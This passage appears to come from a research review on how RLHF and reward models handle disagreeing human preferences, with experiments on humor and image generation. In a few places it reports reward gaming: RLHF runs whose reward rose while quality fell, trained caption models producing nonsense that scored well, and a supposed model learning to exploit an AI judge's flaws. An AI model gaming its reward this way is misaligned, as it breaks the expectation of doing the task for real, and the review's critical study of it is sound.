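In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and stress that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it. Training usually stops before the optimum, so developers would normally see less extreme ratios than those above. But Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't remove the bias, because the model is still moving toward a lopsided target.

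Both papers propose rewarding variety directly. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and set the strength of each separately:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the starting model

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely its outputs were under the starting model. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting α to 1 makes the trained model follow the population's split, apart from the starting model's influence. If people prefer one caption to another 55–45, the model produces the two in about that proportion.

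Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best between these settings, because quality fell when α was too high. They suggest noise as one reason. If the 45% were misclicks, a developer would want the model to ignore them, and magnifying the majority has that effect. The raters in the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may have been random error. The women in Vienna reversed about a quarter of their choices between artworks after a week, so a model that copied the split in such votes would copy a good deal of inconsistency along with the taste.

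### Why familiar text gains an extra advantage

When two captions have exactly equal scores, the formula leaves their starting odds alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that truly equal scores are rare because raters favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r = true quality + α × log(starting probability) + noise

Here α measures the strength of the bias and has nothing to do with the α in the entropy method. The starting model learned from a huge amount of human writing, so the probability it gives a text is a rough measure of how typical that text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives probabilities proportional to

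(starting probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common outputs even more common. If the starting model writes one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, then with γ at 5 the trained model writes it 32 times as often. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates this with a chatbot that answered five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a coffee that got "mugged."

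The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and finds that the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two language models measured typicality, each with a margin of 0.07.

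This is good evidence that typicality goes with higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if clear writing is also more typical, the raters may have been responding to quality. Helpfulness also differs from humor, where surprise is often the point. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula for γ would greatly overstate the sharpening for long texts, because the researchers measured typicality per token (roughly, per word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

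The proposed remedy requires no training. A user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes, and the researchers report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as when the user asks for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, so the probabilities may not add much. Neither method changes what the reward model learned.

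### Rewards that keep track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing each output's single score with a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, every output has an average μ and a spread σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the gap into a probability. A large spread pulls all of an output's predicted results toward 50%. This lets the model recognize a divisive caption even though nobody recorded who voted for what. A mediocre caption beats bad ones and loses to good ones, whereas a divisive one gets close to half the votes against everything.

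D fits this description exactly. It wins 55% of comparisons against both S and A, although everyone agrees that S is better than A. Unlike the single-score model, the new model can match all three results almost perfectly by giving D a slightly higher average than S and a very large spread.

The method also estimates r², the share of the variation in liking that the outputs themselves explain. The researchers tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The simpler version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.53 for the two sets combined, so it detected the mixture without anyone labeling it. For taste, 1 − r² would be similar to the beholder index, but it would count inconsistency as well as private taste.

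A developer still has to decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest being cautious by ranking outputs by a low point in their distribution instead of the average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and a cautious version of their method did so 13% of the time. Caution makes sense when the dispute is about harm. With the three captions, though, it would rank D last, below a pun that everyone likes less than S. A cautious humor model would probably avoid every joke that someone might hate.

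### Protecting the least satisfied group

Maximin objectives deal with disagreement by maximizing the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off:

choose the policy with the highest value of (lowest average reward in any group)

Suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Always writing D gives the 45% nothing, while always writing S gives every reader at least 1 point. Writing D a third of the time and S the rest raises the lowest group average to 1.33 points, which both groups then receive. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes an earlier method of this type as training a compromise.

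Group size doesn't affect a maximin objective. If the people who like D made up 99% of readers instead of 55%, the best policy would still write D only a third of the time. That policy is hard to justify for captions, where a reader who gets a joke they don't like loses a few seconds. A developer also has to decide who counts as a group, and rating studies suggest that age and gender would be poor choices for humor.

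Comparing satisfaction across groups is also difficult. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer can't tell from them whether a score of 2 means the same level of satisfaction in two groups. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A developer who wants a fair outcome should choose the first, but if each person makes only one comparison, the votes split evenly and the developer can't tell which response is which. Under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of tastes. Collecting them is an easy change, because many labelers already judge hundreds of pairs.

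### Mixing several tastes

A model can also keep several tastes and choose among them at random. One version, the maximal lottery, picks the mix of outputs that no other mix beats in an average head-to-head vote. If three equal groups produce a cycle in which each caption beats another by two to one, the lottery uses each caption a third of the time. If one output beats every other, as D does in the main example, the lottery always picks it, so the 45% get their last choice.

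The argument for lotteries is that they have a better worst-case guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by their distortion, which is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Halpern and colleagues summarize the bounds in terms of η, which measures how reliably raters pick what they like more. For large η, the distortion is at least about η for a fitted reward without a KL penalty, and at most about η/2 for a lottery. No method that gets one anonymous comparison from each person can improve on η/2. These bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show that a lottery would produce better captions for an ordinary audience.

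Another version fits several reward models, each with its own consistent taste, that together reproduce the observed split. Drawing one at random for each request adds variety over many requests and still serves minority tastes, but it is slightly less likely to please the reader on any one request. If readers split 55–45 between two captions, always writing the majority's favorite pleases 55% of them, while choosing between the captions in proportion to their support pleases 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%.

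Showing several outputs avoids this problem, since both groups can find something they like. *Hidden Consensus* offers some support for this approach. Twenty people in Malaysia judged three chatbot responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard at least one acceptable response. But people accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. The study therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it provides little evidence about whether they belong to groups with different tastes.

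### Fitting the reward to the person

Gârbacea argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who matches no real person very well. The alternative is a personalized reward model. Most designs avoid training a separate model for each person and give everyone a position in a shared space:

reward for person i = sum over features of (person i's weight × the output's value on that feature)

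The features might correspond to wordplay, cruelty or absurdity, although a trained model's features are rarely so easy to name. One reader's weights could favor dark jokes and another's silly ones. The system learns the features from everybody's data and needs only enough choices from a new reader to estimate that reader's weights. Both groups of caption readers could then get their first choice every time, which none of the other methods can guarantee with a single output.

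Sun and colleagues studied how to estimate a new person's weights from a few example choices without retraining. They proved that the simple transformer they analyzed (a network of the type behind language models) can get some people's preferences wrong even after seeing unlimited choices. It averages the choices and then applies one fixed linear conversion. No such conversion works for everyone, because how often a person picks their favorite can't exceed 100% and so doesn't rise in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. Their claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible seems too strong, since ordinary statistical fitting can recover the weights from enough choices if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs are varied enough. However, real users supply only a few choices.

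Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference leads to a fast answer. A reader who chooses between two captions at once probably has a stronger preference than one who takes ten seconds. Response times could also help without personalization. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under this model, they make it possible to recover a population's average preference from anonymous raters with different tastes. The standard datasets don't yet include response times.

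Response times could be hard to interpret for humor. A fast answer might come from a strong preference or from a bored labeler, and a slow one might mean that the reader took a while to get the joke. Longer captions also take longer to read. A developer would at least have to subtract reading time and test whether people later repeat their quick choices more often than their slow ones.

Personalization has drawbacks besides the data it requires. Gârbacea acknowledges that it risks creating filter bubbles, manipulating people and locking them into their existing values, and proposes keeping safety limits the same for everyone. The weights can also become out of date as a person's taste changes. Some products need to give everyone the same thing. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that one policy for all may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters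 more than individual preferences.

### When averaging is a sensible default

That last point also applies to ordinary creative products. A magazine that prints one caption under a cartoon can't personalize it, so a caption that everyone ranks first or second is a reasonable choice even if a small majority would have preferred another. Averaging also doesn't require a record of who gave each label, which makes the data cheaper to collect and easier to keep private.

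Giving less weight to strong preferences also has a benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If strength counted without limit, a few people who hated a harmless joke could veto it, and raters would learn to exaggerate. Giving each rater one vote is crude, but raters can't easily gain influence by exaggerating.

The loss from averaging depends on the material. In the Vienna study, a perfect consensus score would predict a given woman's choices much better for faces than for abstract art, so a personalized model has less room for improvement with faces. Averaging is also safer when outputs differ mainly in quality and people disagree about each one to a similar degree, since standard training ranks outputs correctly under close to these conditions. A developer could check this by collecting repeated ratings for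 a sample of outputs and comparing how much people disagree about each one.

The case for a single average is weakest for a chatbot that writes a new caption for each user. It could easily give different people different jokes, and it answers the same person many times. Even a developer who keeps one reward can raise β or add an entropy term, so that a 55–45 preference doesn't make the chatbot tell the same joke 98% of the time.

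## Training and judging experiments with humor

A developer who wants one reward for humor needs a lot of human ratings, and the *New Yorker* caption contest has produced hundreds of millions. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, released eight years of them and trained a model to write captions. (This is a different group from the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*.)

### What the caption data record

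The data cover 365 weekly contests, 2.2 million captions and about 284 million ratings. Readers send in roughly 6,000 captions a week, and the magazine's staff remove those that are offensive, contain personal information or aren't funny at all. Visitors to the website then rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average rating is 1.21, and the top ten captions in a contest average 1.82, still below "somewhat funny."

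Like a preference score, an average doesn't show how opinions were divided. An average of 1.82 could mean that 41% of readers found a caption funny and the rest unfunny, or that 82% found it only somewhat funny and the rest unfunny.

The website also shows popular captions more often. In the basic version of its algorithm, the next caption is the one with the highest value of

average rating so far + √(2 ln(4N²) / N)

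where N is the number of ratings the caption already has. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is worth about 0.49 points after 85 ratings and 0.19 after 821, so a caption with a poor average soon stops appearing. Captions in the top 5% received 821 ratings on average and those in the bottom half about 85. This finds the winner efficiently, but it means the data are much more precise about popular captions than about unpopular ones.

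To make preference pairs, the researchers took two captions for the same cartoon and labeled the one with the higher average rating as the winner. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least three times its statistical uncertainty. With 800 ratings per caption, a gap of only about a tenth of a point would pass, assuming that individual ratings typically vary by 0.7 points. Many readers would prefer the losing caption in such a pair.

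### Training a small model to write captions

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment compared several ways of training Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model was already small in 2024, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Each trained version wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons kept out of training. An AI judge then compared each set with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking in that cartoon's caption contest. For the overall win rate, the judge chose the funnier set. For the best-pick win rate, it chose the funniest caption in each set and compared those two.

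| Version of the model | Overall win rate | Best-pick win rate | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 12.6% | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% | 0.60 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.71 |

The human captions had a variety score of 0.75. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, made the model's captions worse, probably because the examples came from each contest's top 1,000 captions and most of those aren't very funny.

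Best-of-N here meant writing 50 captions and keeping the ten that the reward model scored highest. The overall win rate rose by ten points, but the best caption in each set was no better than before, and the sets became less varied. The reward model could apparently remove weak captions but not pick out excellent ones.

RLHF used the same reward model and did worse. Zhang and colleagues tracked both the reward and the overall win rate during training:

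| Training step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| Overall win rate | 17.0% | 24.7% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The win rate of 24.7% comes from step 10. The run started below the untrained model's 25.8% because RLHF needed a simpler prompt. Between steps 10 and 50, the reward rose tenfold while the win rate fell to 5%. The researchers suspect the reward model works for ordinary captions but gives unreliable scores to the unusual ones a model starts to write during training.

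DPO never has to score new captions, which may be why its best captions improved so much. It also didn't reduce variety, even though optimizing against a single reward can make a model strongly favor what only a slim majority prefers. Each cartoon had up to 1,000 training pairs with many different winners, so training raised the probability of many kinds of joke at once. RLHF didn't reduce variety either, although the researchers measured this on a version that had trained only briefly.

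Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 91 cartoons, a ten-point difference in the overall win rate is only about one and a half standard errors, so the gain from best-of-N is uncertain. DPO's gain in best picks is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. The researchers also used the AI judges' verdicts to choose which training settings to report, which probably makes the trained versions look slightly better than they are.

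### How far to trust the win rates

The AI judges were versions of GPT-4. To test them, Zhang and colleagues showed them a contest's top ten captions and ten ranked around 1,000th. The judge used for overall win rates chose the top ten 77.5% of the time, and the judge used for best picks chose them 70.5% of the time. Both were often wrong, even though the two sets were far apart in the ranking. They also tended to choose whichever set came first, which the researchers had to correct for.

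A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the judges on human captions and then used them to compare human captions with AI ones. One comparison shows how much this can matter. When Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, competed against the top ten human captions, the result depended heavily on who was judging:

| Judge | Preferred Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.4% |
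| Six paid crowd workers | 35.4% |
| Former *New Yorker* cartoon editor | 1.6% |

The AI judge rated Claude's captions above those of the best human contestants, but people disagreed. Crowd workers preferred the top ten human captions to Claude's about 65% of the time. In the earlier test, crowd workers preferred the top ten to captions ranked around 1,000th only 57.5% of the time, which suggests that they liked Claude's captions no better than these lower-ranked human ones. The AI judge, by contrast, picked Claude's captions over the lower-ranked human ones 82% of the time.

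The expert found the human captions better phrased and complained that AI is too wordy. He was apparently Robert Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper. The 1.6% figure therefore measures how well Claude satisfied someone who had helped define good *New Yorker* humor, and another professional might have judged Claude less harshly.

### Learning what *New Yorker* readers like

A better judge would help with training and evaluation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried to build one for the same contest. The task was to pick the higher-ranked of two captions, one from the top ten and one ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, chose correctly about 67% of the time.

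The researchers first tried telling models whom to imitate. They wrote nine descriptions of people who might judge the contest, including a literature student, a female lawyer and Mankoff. Telling GPT-4o to judge as the female lawyer worked best, raising its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs. That gain is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. Telling it to judge as Mankoff changed nothing, and most of the descriptions made o3-mini, another OpenAI model, less accurate.

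Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the crowd's choices worked much better, raising accuracy on new cartoons to 82.4% with only 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons. Two other changes helped less. Correcting mistakes in nearly a quarter of the written cartoon descriptions added about one point, and giving the model AI-written explanations of each joke added three.

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as matching human experts. Five experts, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, averaged 78%, and Mankoff scored 85%. The comparison is approximate because the experts judged only 50 such pairs, and their pairs always set the first-ranked caption against the one ranked 1,000th. On closer pairs, with captions ranked in the thirties against captions ranked just above 300th, the model scored 63.2% and the experts averaged 61.6%.

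Most of the evidence suggests that the model learned what one audience likes rather than how to understand humor. Mankoff judged that o1-preview, the model that wrote the explanations, captured the joke more than 85% of the time. So models could already explain these jokes, but they still couldn't tell which ones readers preferred. The votes helped a lot more than the explanations, which helped only a little.

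In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's o3 could identify which of five captions belonged to a cartoon 83% of the time but picked the preferred caption in a pair only 63% of the time. They also tested a professional with long experience of the contest. This expert was right every time on tasks built from captions that had reached the final, but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the pairs that set a top-ten caption against one ranked around 1,000th, and on 40% of the closer pairs. Vural and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing originality and craft while crowds prefer accessible jokes.

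That explanation is plausible, but the expert took only part of the test, and the result is hard to reconcile with the five experts' 78%. In the 2024 study, the former editor chose the top ten over the lower-ranked set 94% of the time, although comparing sets of ten is easier than comparing single captions. Experts may differ in how closely their taste matches the crowd's. In any case, a model's accuracy at predicting votes is a poor measure of how well it understands jokes, because a person can understand every caption and still choose a different winner.

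Fine-tuning on one audience makes sense for a product meant for that audience. A magazine that wants to sort 6,000 submissions could already use the fine-tuned model. But it would be a problem if a developer used the model as a general reward for humor, because Zhou and colleagues tested it only on *New Yorker* votes.

### Whether a model of humor works for another audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested this kind of transfer directly. They trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer, using three audiences:

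- Reddit users, whose upvotes and downvotes show which jokes they liked.
- Paid raters recruited through the data company Scale AI, who judged both human and AI jokes.
- Visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare AI-written one-liners. It supplied 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions.

Their method begins by asking a language model to list several differences between the jokes in each training pair. Grouping similar answers produced 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. The language model then judged which joke in a pair had more of each feature, and a simple statistical model learned how much each feature mattered to a given audience. These were the results, with 50% expected from guessing:

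| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit was the most accurate on its own audience but useless for the other two. The model trained on paid raters did reasonably well on all three, and predicted Reddit votes better than it predicted the paid raters' choices. Reddit pairs are probably easier to predict, so it is fairest to compare models on the same audience. For every audience, the model trained on that audience did best, and the others trailed it by 3 to 26 points.

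Some taste in humor therefore seems to be shared. Tikhonov and Ivanov report that a clear punchline and subverted expectations mattered for all three audiences, while other features mattered only for some. A developer choosing one of these three training sets would do better with the paid raters' set, even though accuracy within their own data was the lowest.

Each audience judged different jokes, though, so the table doesn't isolate differences in taste. Reddit votes depend partly on when someone posted a joke and how many people saw it. A model that learned those patterns would fail elsewhere even if everyone had the same sense of humor. A cleaner experiment would have all three audiences rate the same jokes.

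One of the baselines is also strangely low. When Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a language model which joke was better, it agreed with the paid raters only 32% of the time. Reversing its answers would give 68%, more than the trained model's 64%. Either the scoring counted ties or unusable answers as mistakes, or the language model usually preferred the joke that the raters liked less.

### What the 2026 joke-writing competition showed

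Tikhonov and Ivanov built their model for a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, called MWAHAHA ("Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate"), which was SemEval's first in writing jokes. A system had to write a joke about a given news headline, for instance, or one that included certain words. According to SemEval's web page for the task, *MWAHAHA*, these constraints were meant to encourage new jokes instead of memorized ones. People then compared the jokes of two systems at a time.

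Tikhonov and Ivanov ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. For each task, they had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produce 50 candidate jokes through several rounds of brainstorming. They discarded near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, then used the model trained on Humor Arena to choose the best one. They had hoped to adjust this model to the competition's judges, but couldn't use the trial ratings because of the schedule.

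They argue that choosing a joke is now harder than writing one. The result fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because they didn't enter a version that picked at random from the same 50 candidates. Strong models and good brainstorming prompts could explain most of the success. The 17 features came from English-language jokes, so first place in Chinese could mean either that those features work for Chinese jokes too or that selection didn't matter much.

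The margin in English was modest. Their system had an Elo rating of 1041, which on the usual Elo scale means beating an opponent rated 1000 about 56% of the time. In *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), the organizers told participants that a system's rank depended on how many other participants were significantly better. If the final ranking followed the same rule, first place means nobody was significantly better, and several systems could share it.

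### AI models as judges of humor

Developers would save a lot of money if AI models could replace human raters. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, tested AI models as raters using *Oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. They collected eight answers to each of 200 prompts, including human answers with many, average and few votes, and answers by three AI models. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. The AI models then did the same.

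The models' funniness ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.17 to 0.27. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable because people disagree. But if two people's ratings correlated at 0.25, as they may have in one of the humor studies described earlier, a judge who knew the true consensus would correlate with the average of four raters at about 0.76, far higher than the models did.

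People's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with "empathy", the researchers' term for how easily a reader could relate to the answer. The models' ratings correlated most strongly with novelty. These are only correlations, and people may find an answer easier to relate to because it made them laugh. But the difference is clear in the scores for some answers that made no sense because they had been popular replies to a completely different prompt. People gave these answers 0.68 for funniness, the lowest score of any group of answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 3.29, almost as much as it gave the best human answers.

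Like the invented meme generator described earlier, a model trained to maximize Gemini's scores could learn that answering the wrong question is a good joke. The AI judges did recognize deliberately serious answers as unfunny, so they may be able to filter out answers that contain no joke. But they couldn't reliably tell whether a joke was funny.

GPT-4.1 also scored all three models' answers higher on average than the best human answers, while people rated the models' answers below the average human answers. Using such a judge to measure progress would make AI humor look better than it is, much as the GPT-4 judge did with Claude's captions.

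#### Agreement among AI models

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records from an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each chose one of ten cards in 4,947 rounds that a person had already played. The models played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

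| Comparison | How often the choices matched |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the human player | 10% |
| AI model and the human player | 13–18% |
| Most popular card and the human player | 19% |
| Two different AI models | 21–45% |
| The same AI model, twice | 50–63% |

The models' low match with people doesn't by itself show that they judge humor badly, because only one person played each round and nobody knows how often two people would have chosen the same card. If two people would agree about 20% of the time, the best model would predict a stranger's choice nearly as well as another person would. Always choosing the most popular card did slightly better than any model, but that method used other players' choices, which the models had no access to.

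The agreement among the models is more worrying, and part of it has little to do with humor. DeepSeek's model favored the third card in the list, and Grok 4 favored the last. Four of the five models chose jokes about the body 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and all five chose fewer jokes about politics and identity than people did. Fettach and colleagues found that a formula could predict some models' choices in more than a third of rounds from a card's topic and position alone, without using the sentence the card was supposed to complete.

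The AI judges make many of the same errors, so averaging several judges won't remove those errors the way averaging careless labelers does. A developer could remove the position bias by shuffling the cards, but would need human ratings to correct the topic bias.

#### Agreement with people

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) are more optimistic in *HumorRank*. They had nine models write jokes for the same prompts and used two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to compare the jokes in pairs. They had already rejected judges that favored their own family of models or produced too many ties. Each judge had to name the comic techniques in the better joke and the faults in the worse one. Over 25,200 comparisons, the two judges chose the same winner 83% of the time. Their rankings of the nine models had a correlation of 0.889 (Kendall's τ), meaning they agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of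 models.

That is strong agreement, but it could come from shared biases, so the comparison with people matters more. Three people judged 90 pairs. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is meant to be 0 when raters agree only by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.416 among the three people and 0.432 when Llama was included, so Llama seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

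However, those figures may show no real agreement at all. The statistic compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 90 pairs, Ajayi and Mitra used the winning model's name as the label. With nine equally common names, two labels picked at random would differ eight times in nine, and the formula uses that as its chance rate of disagreement. But each rater chose between only two jokes, so two people flipping coins would disagree half the time, which gives an α of 1 − 0.5/0.889, or about 0.44. The reported agreement among people is slightly lower.

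The same problem may explain the odd statistic in *HumorGen*, an earlier study by the same authors. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of the two AI judges across the whole tournament, because the reported α of 0.658 is what the formula gives for 83% agreement on a two-way choice. So *HumorRank* provides good evidence that AI judges agree with each other, but very little evidence that they agree with people.

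### Reinforcement learning for jokes

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that stays accurate as the model's writing changes, and the evidence about judges suggests that humor doesn't have one yet. In the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) tried to improve the reward by adding a theory of humor. In this theory, a joke creates an incongruity and then resolves it, so that the surprising part turns out to make sense.

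Lange fine-tuned a Qwen3 language model on good human captions from the *New Yorker* contest and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Leaving aside rescaling, the main version of the reward was

½ × humor score + ¼ × log P(cartoon given caption) − ¼ × log P(caption given cartoon)

The humor score came from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on readers' ratings. The middle term measures relevance and is high when a language model could predict the cartoon from the caption. The last term rewards surprising captions, those to which the language model assigns low probability.

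None of the trained versions was funnier than the fine-tuned model they started from. Some were statistically indistinguishable from it, and others ended up producing nonsense that scored well. Changing the training algorithm, including a switch to DPO, didn't help. In a survey, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. They strongly preferred the human captions and did not rate the reinforcement-learning captions above those from the fine-tuned model.

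Lange blames the reward model, which picked the better of two captions only 65% of the time on new cartoons and seems to have relied on tone. For a cartoon with hunters, readers preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists," which works only if one sees the hunters as skin parasites. The reward model picked a generic joke about skin treatment.

The theoretical part of the reward has a flaw of its own. By Bayes' rule, if the two probabilities were perfectly consistent with each other, then

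log P(cartoon given caption) − log P(caption given cartoon) = log P(cartoon) − log P(caption)

Because the cartoon is fixed, training can change only the overall probability of the caption. If relevance and surprise were weighted equally, they would cancel, and the reward would favor captions that are improbable in general. Real language models aren't perfectly consistent, and Lange's setup used different prompts for the two probabilities, so the cancellation would be partial. Even partial cancellation would help explain why the reward could detect surprise but not whether the surprise made sense.

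Reinforcement learning has worked better for judging jokes than for writing them. Vural and colleagues used it to train models to choose between captions, with most of the reward depending on whether the choice was right. On their smallest model, adding reinforcement learning after the earlier stages of training raised accuracy on one ranking task from 57% to 64%. The full training raised their largest model's accuracy on that task from 56% to 76%, but its accuracy stayed near 51% on pairs of captions with closer rankings.

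When a model chooses between two captions that readers have already rated, its choice can be checked against those ratings. They record one audience's taste, but they don't change during training. Captions the model writes itself have no such ratings, so every score is the reward model's estimate. A developer could collect new human ratings as the captions change, which is slower and more expensive but would correct the reward model where it starts to go wrong.

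### Where current models stand

In the two *HumorRank* tournaments, GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons. HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned to write jokes, came third in one and fourth in the other, ahead of some much larger models. AI models judged both tournaments, so the rankings are weak evidence about what people would laugh at.

Human ratings are less favorable, but they cover older models. In the *Oogiri* study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.80 for funniness, compared with 1.91 for an average human answer and 2.56 for the most popular one. The other two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.62 and 1.50. MWAHAHA used human judges and newer models, but it ranked AI systems against one another, so winning it is weak evidence of how a system compares with good human writers.

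These models all have successors that may well be funnier. To find out, researchers could show *New Yorker* readers a current model's captions mixed with human ones, without telling them which are which. Zhang and colleagues proposed a rating game of this kind in 2024.

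## Training and judging experiments with images and fiction

Developers of image generators widely use the same kind of reward model as the caption researchers. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the openly available generators on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, have had some training on human preferences. What these generators learn depends on who compared the pictures and which comparisons the developers kept.

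### How filtering removes disagreement

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, describe a reward model that scores a picture together with its prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, object that its annotators had to match professional artists 80% of the time, and that the training data included only pairs with more than 95% agreement. The *HPSv3* paper mostly confirms this, but the agreement rule was looser and covered less of the data than the criticism suggests.

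For the first rule, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures. Prospective annotators then had to give the approved answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. The artists' agreement rate was 80%. If that means a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, they would pass the test only about 63% of the time. Someone who sided with the majority on 60% of pairs would pass about 5% of the time. The test therefore keeps out careful people with unusual taste as well as careless people.

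The 95% in the second rule is a confidence score rather than a share of votes. In an example from the supplement to *HPSv3*, eight of nine annotators gave the same answer and the score was 0.98. The rule applied to only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. Another 620,000 came from two older datasets and from choices Midjourney users made for themselves, and a filtering model picked the remaining 250,000 from an earlier dataset.

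Even so, a rule like this removes a lot of disagreement. Suppose nine people judge each pair, and a developer keeps the pair if at least eight of them agree:

| How the population divides | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 90–10 | 77% |
| 70–30 | 20% |
| 50–50 | 4% |

Each surviving pair has one winner in the data, so a 70–30 pair that happens to pass looks the same as a pair on which everyone agrees. The reward model trains on many clear cases and few cases where tastes differ.

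Ma and colleagues treat higher agreement as a sign of better data, and report 76.5% agreement in their dataset, compared with 59.9% in the previous one. But agreement also rises when pairs are easier to judge, and their dataset probably has many easy pairs because it compares recent generators with much older ones.

HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty by giving each picture an average score and a spread, much like the method Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for detecting divisive outputs. But the filter discards many of the pairs that would show which pictures divide people.

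The annotators were also fairly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40. The supplement presents this as an advantage because such a group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". That may be the right group for an advertising tool, but a general image generator has many other users.

### Asking for ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models and generators respect a request for an unattractive picture. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities people usually consider faults, such as poor lighting, missing detail or negative emotion. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Another language model judged which picture better fitted the rewritten prompt. In a separate check, its judgments agreed closely with people's.

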